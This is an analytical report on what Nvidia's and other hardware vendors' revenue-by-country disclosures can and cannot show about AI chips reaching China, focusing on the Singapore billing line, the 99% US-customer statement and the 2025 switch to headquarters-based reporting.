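# What chipmakers' and server vendors' financial disclosures show about AI chips reaching China

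## How an AI chip is sold, and what companies must disclose about where

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has required a licence to send China the most capable accelerators, the chips built to train and run AI models. Most of these come from Nvidia, a Californian company. No public register records where they end up, but listed companies must publish their revenue by country, and analysts and journalists check those figures for signs of chips reaching China.

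The figures need careful reading because accountants designed them for investors. Nvidia (2026) reported $7.9 billion of revenue under "China (including Hong Kong)" for the three months to July 2026 in its 10-Q, the quarterly report that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That figure covers sales to direct customers with a head office there. Some of the goods may have gone to other countries, and chips now running in China may be counted under another country. Following a single sale shows why.

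### One accelerator, four countries

Nvidia designs accelerators and pays other firms to manufacture them. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some end customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders such as Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo and Gigabyte, or through distributors and resellers. Only a few distributors are large, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely deal with the end customer and usually work through resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world.

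In a hypothetical sale along the longest of these routes, a server maker headquartered in Taiwan does its purchasing through a subsidiary in Singapore.

1. Nvidia invoices the Singapore subsidiary and delivers the accelerators to the server maker's factory in Mexico. The server maker is now Nvidia's customer of record, the firm that Nvidia books as its buyer.
2. The factory builds the accelerators into servers, and the server maker invoices a distributor for them.
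3. The distributor invoices a reseller. The reseller invoices a cloud company, which installs the servers in a data centre in Malaysia.
4. The cloud company invoices its tenants for computing time. One of the tenants is a company in Beijing.

Nvidia's revenue comes entirely from the first step, and four different countries have some claim to it:

| Term | Meaning | In this sale |
|---|---|---|
| Billing location | Country of the address to which the seller sends the invoice | Singapore |
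| Headquarters location | Country where the customer named on the invoice has its head office | Taiwan |
| Shipping location | Country to which the seller delivers the goods | Mexico |
| End-use location | Country where the chip finally runs | Malaysia |

Nvidia sorted its sales by customers' billing location until late 2025, which would have made this sale Singaporean. It has since sorted them by customers' headquarters location, which would make the sale Taiwanese. It would not count as Malaysian under either method. China does not appear in the table, although a Beijing company is using the chips.

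After a chipmaker sells an accelerator, the server maker, distributor, reseller and cloud company each book revenue from it, using their own methods of assigning sales to countries. Adding Nvidia's sales to Supermicro's therefore counts some chips twice.

Not every sale involves all of these steps. Nvidia calls a company that buys from it a "direct customer" and one that buys through a direct customer an "indirect customer". Large cloud companies and AI developers appear in both groups because they sometimes order from Nvidia and sometimes from a firm that builds their servers.

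A customer's headquarters can be far from the end user. In a footnote to its 10-K, or annual report, for fiscal 2026, the year that ended on 25 January 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $42.3 billion of revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan. It estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from those customers came from end customers based in the United States and Europe. Most of the revenue listed under Taiwan therefore comes from server makers filling orders for Western companies. The footnote gives no country for the other 24%. The 76% is also based on where the end customers are based, which is a weak guide to where the chips run if the customer is a cloud company with data centres on several continents.

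### What the licence requirement covers

A controlled chip is an accelerator that needs a US licence to go to China. The controls apply to two product classes, 3A090 and 4A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines with performance thresholds (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The controls cover chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applies to computers containing such chips as well as to the chips themselves, so building an accelerator into a server does not exempt it.

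A licence permits a particular export and can carry conditions. Nvidia's licences for its H200, an improved H100, allowed small quantities to go to specific customers in China, but required the chips to be inspected in the United States before delivery. Importing them there for inspection triggered a 25% tariff, which Nvidia could not pass on to its buyers.

A licence cannot track the chip. Ansari points out that export controls provide no way to check who uses the goods after the sale or to detect shipments through third countries, though they depend on both.

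### Three ways for a Chinese company to get computing power

The simplest way to get AI chips into China is to buy ones that the US government allows there. Chips below the export-control thresholds need no licence. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under them and sold it in China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government began to require one. Sales under a licence are also lawful, but they have been small and erratic. The Chinese government restricted purchases of the H200, and in the quarter to July 2026 licensed shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or less than $0.9 billion. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the next quarter and then stopped shipping them.

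Offshore use means that a Chinese company uses chips in a data centre outside China, either its own or someone else's. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter needed a licence to send a controlled chip to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chip was delivered. Selling H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore required a licence. But BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, until November 2026, US export controls therefore did not bar a data centre from offering remote access to customers in China. On this reading, the Beijing tenant in the invented sale was not breaking the law.

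That changed on 19 November 2026. The new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), requires a licence to export or transfer accelerators when the seller knows they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. That is about 760 H100s. Data centres already providing that much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The rule also requires a licence for controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has a US headquarters or parent. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

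Under the ordinary reading of the old rules, renting chips remotely to Chinese companies is lawful until November 2026, but BIS may not accept that reading in every case. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely.

Moving a controlled chip to China without the required licence, known as diversion, has been illegal since the controls began. Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what distributors and resellers do with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them, Avellar and Grunewald write. Warning signs in a transaction oblige the seller to ask questions, and avoiding the answers does not protect it. Foreign resellers are also liable, because US export law applies to the goods wherever they are, but BIS may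 need another government's cooperation to see their records.

Records of where chips go can also be false. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Supermicro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, dummy servers repackaged with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for real ones that had already gone to China.

Offshore use and diversion can begin with the same entry in a company's accounts, which makes them hard for a reader to tell apart. If the reseller in the invented sale had sent the servers to Shenzhen instead of Malaysia, Nvidia would still have issued the same invoice to the same Singapore subsidiary and reported the same figures in its revenue table.

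### What the accounting rules ask for

Nvidia and Supermicro report under US accounting standards, which cover segment reporting in ASC 280. Samsung and SK Hynix, the Korean makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the stacked memory that accelerators need), report under international standards, which cover it in IFRS 8. The two standards have nearly identical rules on geographic disclosure.

The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 8 Operating Segments* requires a company to report two figures: revenue from its home country and total revenue from all foreign countries. If revenue from one foreign country is material, the company must report it separately. It must also state how it assigns revenue to countries. ASC 280 has the same three requirements.

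Neither standard prescribes the basis for assigning sales to countries. A company may use billing, headquarters or shipping location, provided it states which, and it may later switch. Companies must also judge which countries' sales are material. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence investors' decisions, but neither standard sets a percentage threshold for countries. A company whose sales to Malaysia double may therefore still report them under "Other".

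This freedom has limits. Deloitte's *5.2 Basis of Presentation for Entity-Wide Disclosures* notes that revenue in the country tables should reconcile to the total in the company's main accounts, so a new basis can move a sale from Singapore to Taiwan but cannot remove it from the total. Both standards let a company omit the breakdown if producing it is impracticable (under IFRS 8, if the information is unavailable and would be excessively costly to develop), but the company must disclose the omission. In the United States, this exception should be "unusual and infrequent", according to Deloitte's *5.6 Impracticability*. The SEC's staff also write to companies about their filings, and EY's guide to segment reporting (2026) lists revenue from individual foreign countries and from major customers among the subjects they frequently raise.

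IFRS 8 and ASC 280 require companies to report revenue by product and by country, but not by product within each country. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $193.7 billion from data-centre products and $16.0 billion from gaming. It separately reported $19.7 billion from customers with headquarters in China, but its tables do not show how much of that came from accelerators and how much from gaming graphics cards.

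The standards are more exact about large customers. If a single customer provides 10% or more of revenue, the company must disclose this and the amount. It must count firms it knows to be under common control as one customer, but it need not name the customer. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia had two direct customers above the 10% threshold, at 22% and 14% of revenue, and named neither.

Nvidia's largest direct customer accounted for 22 per cent of its $215.9 billion revenue, or about $47 billion. That is more than Nvidia's entire revenue from Taiwan, from China or from "Other", so the customer must have its headquarters in the United States. The 10 per cent disclosure rule is of little use for finding Chinese buyers, however. Ten per cent of revenue was $21.6 billion, which exceeded Nvidia's entire revenue from China, so Nvidia would not have had to report a major customer there even if one company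 had made all the purchases. In fiscal 2025, when Nvidia was smaller and its revenue from China was $25.0 billion, a Chinese customer could in principle have crossed the threshold.

Neither standard requires a company to disclose where its products end up or who uses them. This is consistent with the purpose of IFRS 8, which is to help investors judge a company's business and the economic environments it operates in. For that purpose, who owes the company money matters more than where its chips run. Both standards also apply mainly to companies with publicly traded shares or debt. A privately owned reseller or cloud company, such as the one where the chips in the invented sale last changed hands, may publish no revenue by country.

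The US government has better records of shipments. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file the details electronically. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can consult these filings, but the government keeps them from the public for commercial and national-security reasons.

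## Nvidia's Singapore revenue line, 2022 to July 2025

Shipment filings are confidential, so people looking for signs of chips on their way to China have mostly used Nvidia's table of revenue by country. They argued most about the Singapore line. In the three months to July 2025, Nvidia booked $10.2 billion there, more than in Taiwan and almost four times the China figure. Singapore has little room for new data centres and close business ties to China, so some readers suspected that Chinese buyers were behind the invoices. Nvidia and the Singapore government replied that international companies do their billing there.

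Nvidia's Singapore revenue line shows sales invoiced to Singapore. It ends with the July 2025 quarter because Nvidia switched in November 2025 to reporting revenue by where customers are headquartered.

### The figures

Nvidia's 10-Qs cover the first three quarters of each fiscal year and its 10-K covers the whole year, so figures for the January quarter must be calculated by subtraction. Nvidia's *Notes to the Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) lists Singapore revenue of $23,684 million for fiscal 2025, and its *Segment Information* (2024) for the October 2024 quarter lists $17,356 million for the first nine months. Singapore revenue for the quarter to January 2025 was therefore $6,328 million. The July 2022 figures come from a similar subtraction, and their total matches the $6,704 million in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* (2023).

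Revenue by billing location, in $ million, with the share of Nvidia's total revenue in brackets:

| Quarter ending | Singapore | United States | Taiwan | China (incl. Hong Kong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 454 (5%) | 1,932 (23%) | 2,777 (34%) | 2,081 (25%) |
| July 2022 | 973 (15%) | 1,989 (30%) | 1,204 (18%) | 1,602 (24%) |
| October 2022 | 536 (9%) | 2,148 (36%) | 1,153 (19%) | 1,148 (19%) |
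| January 2023 | 325 (5%) | 2,223 (37%) | 1,852 (31%) | 954 (16%) |
| April 2023 | 762 (11%) | 2,385 (33%) | 1,796 (25%) | 1,590 (22%) |
| July 2023 | 1,042 (8%) | 6,043 (45%) | 2,839 (21%) | 2,740 (20%) |
| October 2023 | 2,702 (15%) | 6,302 (35%) | 4,333 (24%) | 4,030 (22%) |
| January 2024 | 2,325 (11%) | 12,236 (55%) | 4,437 (20%) | 1,946 (9%) |
| April 2024 | 4,037 (16%) | 13,496 (52%) | 4,373 (17%) | 2,491 (10%) |
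| July 2024 | 5,622 (19%) | 13,022 (43%) | 5,740 (19%) | 3,667 (12%) |
| October 2024 | 7,697 (22%) | 14,800 (42%) | 5,153 (15%) | 5,416 (15%) |
| January 2025 | 6,328 (16%) | 19,939 (51%) | 5,307 (13%) | 5,534 (14%) |
| April 2025 | 9,017 (20%) | 20,739 (47%) | 7,158 (16%) | 5,522 (13%) |
| July 2025 | 10,156 (22%) | 23,470 (50%) | 8,529 (18%) | 2,769 (6%) |

Nvidia's Singapore revenue rose from $2.3 billion (8% of the total) in fiscal 2023 to $6.8 billion (11%) in fiscal 2024 and $23.7 billion (18%) in fiscal 2025. It has exceeded the China line in every quarter since January 2024 and the Taiwan line in every quarter since October 2024.

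The October 2023 quarter was the one that first drew attention. In its *Segment Information* (2023), Nvidia reported $2,702 million from Singapore, against $536 million a year earlier. That is a fivefold rise, in a period when its total revenue tripled. (NBC Washington gave the earlier figure as $562 million, but the 404.1% growth rate in the same story only works with $536 million.)

The fivefold figure depends heavily on its starting point, though, because Singapore revenue had just fallen by almost half from $973 million in the July 2022 quarter. Measured from that quarter, it grew 2.8-fold by October 2023, less than the 3.8-fold growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

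### How Nvidia's footnotes changed

Nvidia's explanation of its Singapore revenue got longer as that revenue grew. In the 10-Q for the April 2023 quarter, Nvidia (2023) described the revenue table as based on customers' "invoicing address" and warned that the end customer might be elsewhere. The October 2023 filing had a single sentence on billing location and no comment on Singapore.

By the July 2024 quarter, Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2024) had extended the warning to shipping location, with Singapore as the example. Nvidia wrote that most shipments associated with Singapore revenue went elsewhere "and shipments to Singapore were insignificant". It repeated this for the October 2024 quarter.

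Nvidia's 10-K of 26 February 2025 included a separate footnote on Singapore. Nvidia said customers used Singapore "to centralize invoicing" while the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". It also quantified the "insignificant" shipments to Singapore, putting them at less than 2% of total revenue in fiscal 2025.

Two per cent of Nvidia's revenue is $2.6 billion, so goods delivered to Singapore accounted for at most that much. This ceiling is higher than the whole Singapore line two years earlier, but it is at most 11% of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore. At least 89% of the revenue on the line therefore came from goods that Nvidia delivered to other countries, and Nvidia did not publish a list of them.

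A week before that filing, Singapore's Second Minister for Trade and Industry, Tan See Leng, said that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's total revenue, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). He said the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore involved no shipments into the country. One per cent of fiscal 2025 revenue would be $1.3 billion. Tan's figure is compatible with the one in the filing, since both are upper limits.

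Both figures could be accurate and still leave out some of the Nvidia chips that entered Singapore. If a server maker's factory in Taiwan sends finished servers to a data centre in Singapore, Nvidia's own shipment went to Taiwan. Nvidia's 2% therefore excludes those servers, as does Tan's 1% if it counts only Nvidia's own deliveries.

In its next 10-Q, for the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia dropped the 2% figure. It instead stated in its *Notes to Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) that more than 99% of the "controlled Data Center compute revenue" billed to Singapore was for orders from US-based customers. It repeated the claim for the July 2025 quarter. Its footnotes before April 2025 had covered where the goods went but not who ordered them.

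### The dispute, from 2023 to DeepSeek

Most of the competing explanations were circulating within days of the October 2023 filing. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, collected several from social media. One commenter, a former director of the Singapore state investment company Temasek, suggested that the chips were for local data centres. An analyst quoted by NBC Washington thought the same.

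Data Center Dynamics was doubtful because Singapore's roughly 70 data centres were mostly full and could not house large numbers of Nvidia's power-hungry processors without major upgrades to electricity and cooling. The government had recently ended a three-year moratorium on new construction, but had allowed only 80 megawatts, split between four companies. Nvidia's later shipping figures also support this doubt, subject to the reservation about finished servers.

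Another commenter pointed out that the billing location isn't necessarily where the chips are used. A student suggested, without offering evidence, that Chinese companies were setting up shell companies in Singapore to get around US sanctions, and the idea persisted.

Nvidia's Singapore revenue became a political issue after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 was cheap and openly available, and its success raised questions about how Chinese developers were getting their chips. US lawmakers wrote to Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, calling for strict licensing requirements for countries unwilling to curb shipments to China. According to TrendForce, they singled out Singapore. In Nvidia's latest filing at the time, for October 2024, Singapore accounted for 22% of revenue, second only to the United States. A month after the letter, Nvidia's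 10-K showed that the Singapore line had since fallen, and Chen put the drop at 18% in *Nvidia's global chessboard*.

The suspicion rested on circumstantial evidence. Nvidia reported very large revenue for a small country, that revenue grew fast during a period of export controls, and many Chinese technology firms, most famously TikTok, have offices in Singapore. Tan answered that global companies commonly centralise billing in a hub and have the goods delivered elsewhere. Tan also described Singapore as a trusted business hub with strict laws, including one that regulates transfers of strategic goods.

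These positions are closer than they sound, because a Chinese multinational can centralise its invoicing in Singapore just as an American one can, and Tan's description would fit both. A Chinese buyer on the Singapore line could also have been acting lawfully. In the April 2023 quarter Nvidia was selling the A800 and H800, accelerators made for China that, like the later H20, at first needed no licence. Chinese companies could therefore have been paying some of these invoices without anyone diverting controlled chips, and we cannot distinguish the two cases from the revenue line.

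### What each explanation predicts

The US government first required licences for Nvidia's A100 and H100 during the quarter to October 2022. In the quarter before that, Singapore already accounted for 14.5% of Nvidia's revenue, practically the same share that caused alarm in late 2023. The share then fell for two quarters, to 5%. This pattern does not fit a route around US controls, which would be expected to produce a small share before the controls existed and a growing one when they tightened.

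The pattern was similar after BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. In the following quarter, Singapore revenue fell by 14% while Nvidia's total revenue rose by 22%. Singapore revenue then rose by 74% in the quarter to April 2024. New evasion channels may take a few months to set up, which could explain the later rise, but a theory that allows for delays of unspecified length predicts very little.

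Under the billing explanation, by contrast, large international customers were invoiced through Singapore, so the line should have grown roughly in step with Nvidia's sales of AI hardware. Between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, Singapore revenue grew 10.4-fold, and Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue, which covers accelerators and the systems built around them but not networking, grew 9.0-fold. The China and Taiwan lines only tripled.

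Singapore revenue tracked Nvidia's overall growth less closely in the first half of fiscal 2026. It almost doubled from a year earlier, while data-centre compute revenue rose by 62% and revenue billed to the United States by 67%. Something other than general growth was pushing it up. Perhaps more customers were moving their invoicing to Singapore, or those already invoiced there were increasing their purchases faster than others, but Nvidia did not explain the rise.

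*Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) reported that between the July 2024 and July 2025 quarters, Nvidia's China revenue fell from $3.7 billion to $2.8 billion, while its Singapore revenue rose by about 80%, or $4.5 billion. Because China's revenue fell by only $0.9 billion, existing Chinese customers moving their billing to Singapore could explain only a fifth of Singapore's rise. This does not rule out new Chinese demand, which could have been larger than anything previously billed to China.

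Nvidia's reliance on a few very large customers weakens all these comparisons. In the October 2024 quarter, three direct customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue, or about $4.2 billion, when the entire Singapore line was $7.7 billion. In the July 2025 quarter, its second-largest direct customer accounted for 16%, or about $7.5 billion, equal to nearly three-quarters of the Singapore line. Nvidia did not disclose where it sent these customers' invoices. If one of them had moved its purchasing office into or out of Singapore, the line could have risen or fallen by billions of dollars without any change in where the chips went.

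The growth figures therefore count against the simplest version of the suspicion, that export controls created the Singapore line. But they only weakly support the billing explanation, which would fit almost any revenue pattern because a company can choose its invoicing address for reasons of tax, staffing or convenience. Only information about the customers could settle the question, and the 99% statement is the closest Nvidia came to providing it.

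### What the 99% statement covers

Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the July 2025 quarter defines "Controlled Data Center compute" as products that meet the characteristics of export classifications 3A090.a or 4A090.a. The previous quarter's filing had also listed examples, including the A100, H100, H200, B200, GB200, A800 and H800.

If all of the $10,156 million billed to Singapore came from controlled products, less than 1% of it, or at most about $100 million, would be for customers based outside the United States. For the first half of the fiscal year, when Nvidia billed $19,173 million to Singapore, the limit is about $190 million. Both limits are lower if controlled products made up only part of the revenue billed to Singapore.

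If that claim is right, and "US-based customers" has its ordinary meaning, then the Singapore line of mid-2025 was almost entirely irrelevant to direct sales of these products to Chinese companies. The table would also have understated American demand. Nvidia reported that customers outside the United States provided 50% of its revenue that quarter, but adding the whole Singapore line to the US line would raise the American share from 50% to 72%.

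The number deserves some weight because companies risk legal action if they mislead investors in SEC filings. But Nvidia did not explain how it calculated the number, and 10-Qs are unaudited. Nvidia dropped the line before its next annual report, so the claim never went through a year-end audit either.

Nvidia's claim also covers only the two quarters from late January to July 2025. Over the previous three fiscal years the company billed $32.8 billion to Singapore, including the sums that started the argument in 2023 and revived it after DeepSeek, and its filings give no equivalent figure for that money. Customers who were 99% American in 2025 may well have been mostly American in 2024, but that is an inference. The unexplained growth in the first half of fiscal 2026 is a reason for some caution, because the mix of customers may have changed.

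The statement does not cover networking equipment, gaming cards or other goods, whose buyers could have been based anywhere. Nvidia did not publish the mix of goods billed to Singapore, but data-centre compute made up 72% of its total revenue in the July 2025 quarter. If the Singapore line had the same mix, about $7.4 billion of it was compute and $2.8 billion was these other goods.

The omission of the H20 from the list of examples is more serious. The US government imposed the chip's licence requirement on 9 April 2025 through a separate notice based on memory and interconnect bandwidth, not through the export classifications. The H20 was a controlled chip from that date, but it apparently remained outside Nvidia's definition of "controlled Data Center compute", so H20s billed to Singapore would not have affected the 99% figure.

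In the July 2025 quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to "an unrestricted customer outside of China", more than six times the $100 million limit. It did not name the customer or the billing location.

In the April quarter, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement took effect. If it billed all of them to China, other products made up only about $0.9 billion of the $5.5 billion China line. In the July quarter, Nvidia sold no H20s to China-based customers, yet the China line was $2.8 billion. Either sales of other products to China roughly tripled in three months, or Nvidia had billed a good part of the April quarter's H20s outside China, possibly to Singapore or Taiwan. Such sales would have been lawful before 9 April. Those billed to Singapore would have put Chinese demand on the Singapore line while leaving the 99% statement true.

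### Who is a "US-based customer"?

Nvidia defined the products in its footnote but did not specify whether "orders from U.S.-based customers" refers to direct or indirect customers.

If Nvidia's statement about US-based customers refers to direct customers, it would count a US server maker that buys accelerators through a Singapore office, whoever bought the servers afterwards. The statement would be true even if some of those servers ended up in China. Supermicro is a Californian company, so if the allegations in the 2026 smuggling case are correct, Nvidia could have recorded the chips in those servers as an ordinary sale to an American customer. The same applies to servers that an American firm sells to a cloud company in Asia. If Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over its Nvidia chips, bought from a server maker, it would not need to appear in the figures as a Singapore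 customer.

On the other reading, Nvidia classified the revenue by the company that wanted the computing power rather than the firm it invoiced. An order from a Taiwanese server maker's Singapore subsidiary would count as American if the servers were for a US cloud company. The statement would then be more informative, because it would cover the buyers of the finished servers, but also less certain. Nvidia says it estimates indirect-customer revenue from purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources, and warns that the actual figures may differ.

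"Based" is ambiguous too. A Chinese group's American subsidiary, such as the US unit of the server maker Inspur, has an address in the United States and a parent in China. Its orders would fall in the remaining 1% if Nvidia went by the ultimate parent, as BIS does, but in the 99% if Nvidia went by the address of the firm that placed the order.

Even in the most favourable case, where the customers are the final owners of the servers and have American parent companies, Chinese companies could still use the chips outside China. For example, an American cloud company could rent out chips in Malaysia to a company in Beijing and still be US-based in every sense of the phrase.

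Nvidia made its statement about Singapore because people were asking about that revenue line. In the July 2025 quarter, it billed another $10.3 billion to Taiwan and "Other" combined, slightly more than it billed to Singapore. It did not disclose how much of that $10.3 billion was for US-based customers.

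## What Nvidia's switch to customer headquarters hid and revealed

Nvidia dropped the Singapore line on 19 November 2025, in its 10-Q for the three months to October. It began sorting revenue by where customers are headquartered instead of where they are billed, and it recalculated earlier periods the same way, so readers can compare the two methods on the same sales. Sorting by headquarters puts about $7.9 billion more of fiscal 2025 revenue on the China line than sorting by billing location.

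Few people outside the industry noticed the switch at the time. A year later it caused a political dispute, because Nvidia had made it while US officials were investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company.

### The new table

The table for the July 2025 quarter had five lines (the United States, Singapore, Taiwan, China and "Other"), and the October table has four. In a footnote, Nvidia explained that the billing location "often reflected a customer's centralized invoicing location" while the products almost always went elsewhere, and that headquarters better showed where its revenue came from. If an American cloud company receives its invoices in Singapore, its purchases now count as American. A company with its head office in Singapore falls under "Other", which came to only $1.1 billion in the October quarter.

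Customers outside the United States provided 50% of Nvidia's revenue in the July filing and 31% in the October filing. The entire drop came from the change in method. When Nvidia later published the July quarter on the new basis, the foreign share was 30%, so it had risen by one point between the two quarters.

Nvidia kept a warning that the end customer and the shipping location might differ from the headquarters location. By its 10-Q for July 2026, it had specified that it meant the headquarters "of direct customers". The table therefore sorts direct customers by headquarters, and many of them are server makers and distributors.

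The switch left unclear whether an order from a Chinese group's American unit, such as Inspur's, counts as American or Chinese. This matters for the current investigations because The Business Times' *Megaspeed records reveal US$13 billion in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit* (2026) named an Inspur-linked supplier among the companies Megaspeed dealt with.

The new basis makes it easier to match Nvidia's biggest customers to countries. Four direct customers each accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the October 2025 quarter, and the smallest, at 11%, bought about $6.3 billion worth. The China and "Other" lines together came to only $4.1 billion, so all four must have had their headquarters in the United States or Taiwan. Readers could not have worked this out from the billing table, because Nvidia can invoice one customer in several countries.

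Along with the Singapore line, Nvidia dropped the footnote on it, including the 99% statement about US-based customers.

### Two fiscal years, counted both ways

Voronoi (2025), a data-visualisation site, published the full set of fiscal 2025 figures by billing location. Nvidia gave the headquarters figures for fiscal 2024 and 2025 in its latest 10-K, and the billing figures for fiscal 2024 are the sums of the four quarters. All amounts are in $ billion:

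| | 2024, billing | 2024, headquarters | Change | 2025, billing | 2025, headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.0 | 31.5 | +4.6 | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Taiwan | 13.4 | 14.9 | +1.5 | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| China (incl. Hong Kong) | 10.3 | 12.3 | +2.0 | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Other | 3.4 | 2.1 | −1.3 | 7.9 | 4.4 | −3.5 |
| Singapore | 6.8 | no line | −6.8 | 23.7 | no line | −23.7 |

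Classifying fiscal 2025 revenue by customer headquarters raises Nvidia's China line by 46%, from 13% of revenue to 19%. Companies with headquarters in China or Hong Kong had therefore bought at least $7.9 billion of goods that Nvidia billed to other countries. This is a minimum because the recast also removed from the China line any sales billed to the Chinese offices of foreign companies. If those sales were $1 billion, the Chinese purchases billed abroad would be $8.9 billion. Using the $7.9 billion figure, the old table's China line left out almost a third of what Chinese customers bought.

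None of this is evidence of diversion, because Chinese companies could lawfully buy H20s and other goods that year, wherever they were invoiced. Nvidia did not publish which products made up the $7.9 billion, so any estimate of how many chips it bought rests on assumptions. Someone planning to divert controlled chips would also have good reason to let a non-Chinese company place the order, and those sales would fall outside the China line under either method.

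The headquarters figures are no better a guide to where the chips are used. A Chinese server maker may sell its servers abroad, and a Chinese internet company may run its servers in Malaysia. When a Chinese company buys servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, Nvidia reports the revenue from their chips under Taiwan. The $25.0 billion is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the value of the Nvidia hardware that went to China.

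The $7.9 billion can't be traced to Singapore by subtraction, because only the net change for each location is known. Singapore lost $23.7 billion in the recast and the United States gained $16.2 billion, which leaves $7.5 billion, close to China's gain. But Taiwan also gained $3.0 billion, and "Other" lost $3.5 billion. Nvidia could have billed the Chinese customers in Taiwan, in the United States or in any of the countries under "Other". The figures would still add up if none of the $7.9 billion had ever been on the Singapore line.

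The recast figures support part of what Nvidia and the Singapore government had said about centralised invoicing. Nvidia now counts every customer headquartered in Singapore under "Other", which totalled $4.4 billion in fiscal 2025. So at least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore, or 82%, was for companies headquartered elsewhere. The same calculation gives at least 91% for the July 2025 quarter. But these companies could be Chinese as well as American.

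The figures give less support to the idea that the Singapore line had always been almost entirely American. If the 99% US share that Nvidia gave for controlled products in mid-2025 had applied to the whole line in fiscal 2025, about $23.4 billion should have moved to the US line, but that line rose by only $16.2 billion. Either the US share of the Singapore line was lower that year, or about $7 billion billed to US addresses was for companies based elsewhere. Some of the gap could also come from the 99% statement using a different definition of a customer.

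In fiscal 2024 the China line rises by $2.0 billion, or 20%. Between the two years, total purchases by Chinese-headquartered customers doubled, while the net amount billed outside China almost quadrupled. Chinese buyers were evidently having a larger share of their purchases billed abroad. The reason could simply be that one or two large companies moved their purchasing to an overseas office.

### The spring of 2025

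Annual totals cannot settle where Nvidia billed its Chinese customers, but two quarters in 2025 offer a better clue. Nvidia reported both quarters by billing location first and by headquarters location later. The recast changed the lines as follows, in $ billion:

| | Quarter to April 2025 | Quarter to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +4.9 | +9.4 |
| Taiwan | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| China (incl. Hong Kong) | +4.1 | +1.2 |
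| Other | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Singapore | −9.0 | −10.2 |

In the July quarter the US line gained almost as much as Singapore lost, as one would expect if Singapore's customers were nearly all American. In the April quarter it gained only a little over half as much, and China gained $4.1 billion.

The obvious difference between the two quarters is that Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the April quarter and none to China-based customers in the July quarter. The simplest explanation is that Chinese companies bought a large part of those H20s on invoices addressed to Singapore, as they legally could until 9 April.

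This would also explain why, in the old table, China's purchases of other products seemed to triple between the two quarters. Counted by customers' headquarters location, they fell from about $5.1 billion to $4.0 billion.

The evidence is still circumstantial. For example, Nvidia could have billed Chinese companies in Taiwan and billed Taiwanese server makers a similar amount in Singapore, so that the two cancelled out in the Taiwan figure. But this explanation is less natural, because it requires both amounts to have shrunk by billions of dollars in the same three months, just as H20 sales to China stopped.

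### What is on the China line now

Nvidia's revenue from customers with headquarters in China fell to $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026, from $25.0 billion the year before. By quarter, in $ million:

| Quarter ending | China by billing | China by headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 5,416 | 8,142 |
| January 2025 | 5,534 | 7,818 |
| April 2025 | 5,522 | 9,659 |
| July 2025 | 2,769 | 3,985 |
| October 2025 | not published | 2,973 |
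| January 2026 | not published | 3,060 |
| April 2026 | not published | 4,550 |
| July 2026 | not published | 7,880 |

Some of these numbers are differences between cumulative figures in Nvidia's filings. The old table, which counted revenue by billing location, also hid a rise. It showed Chinese revenue as flat for the three quarters up to April 2025, but by headquarters location Chinese revenue rose 24% in the last of those quarters.

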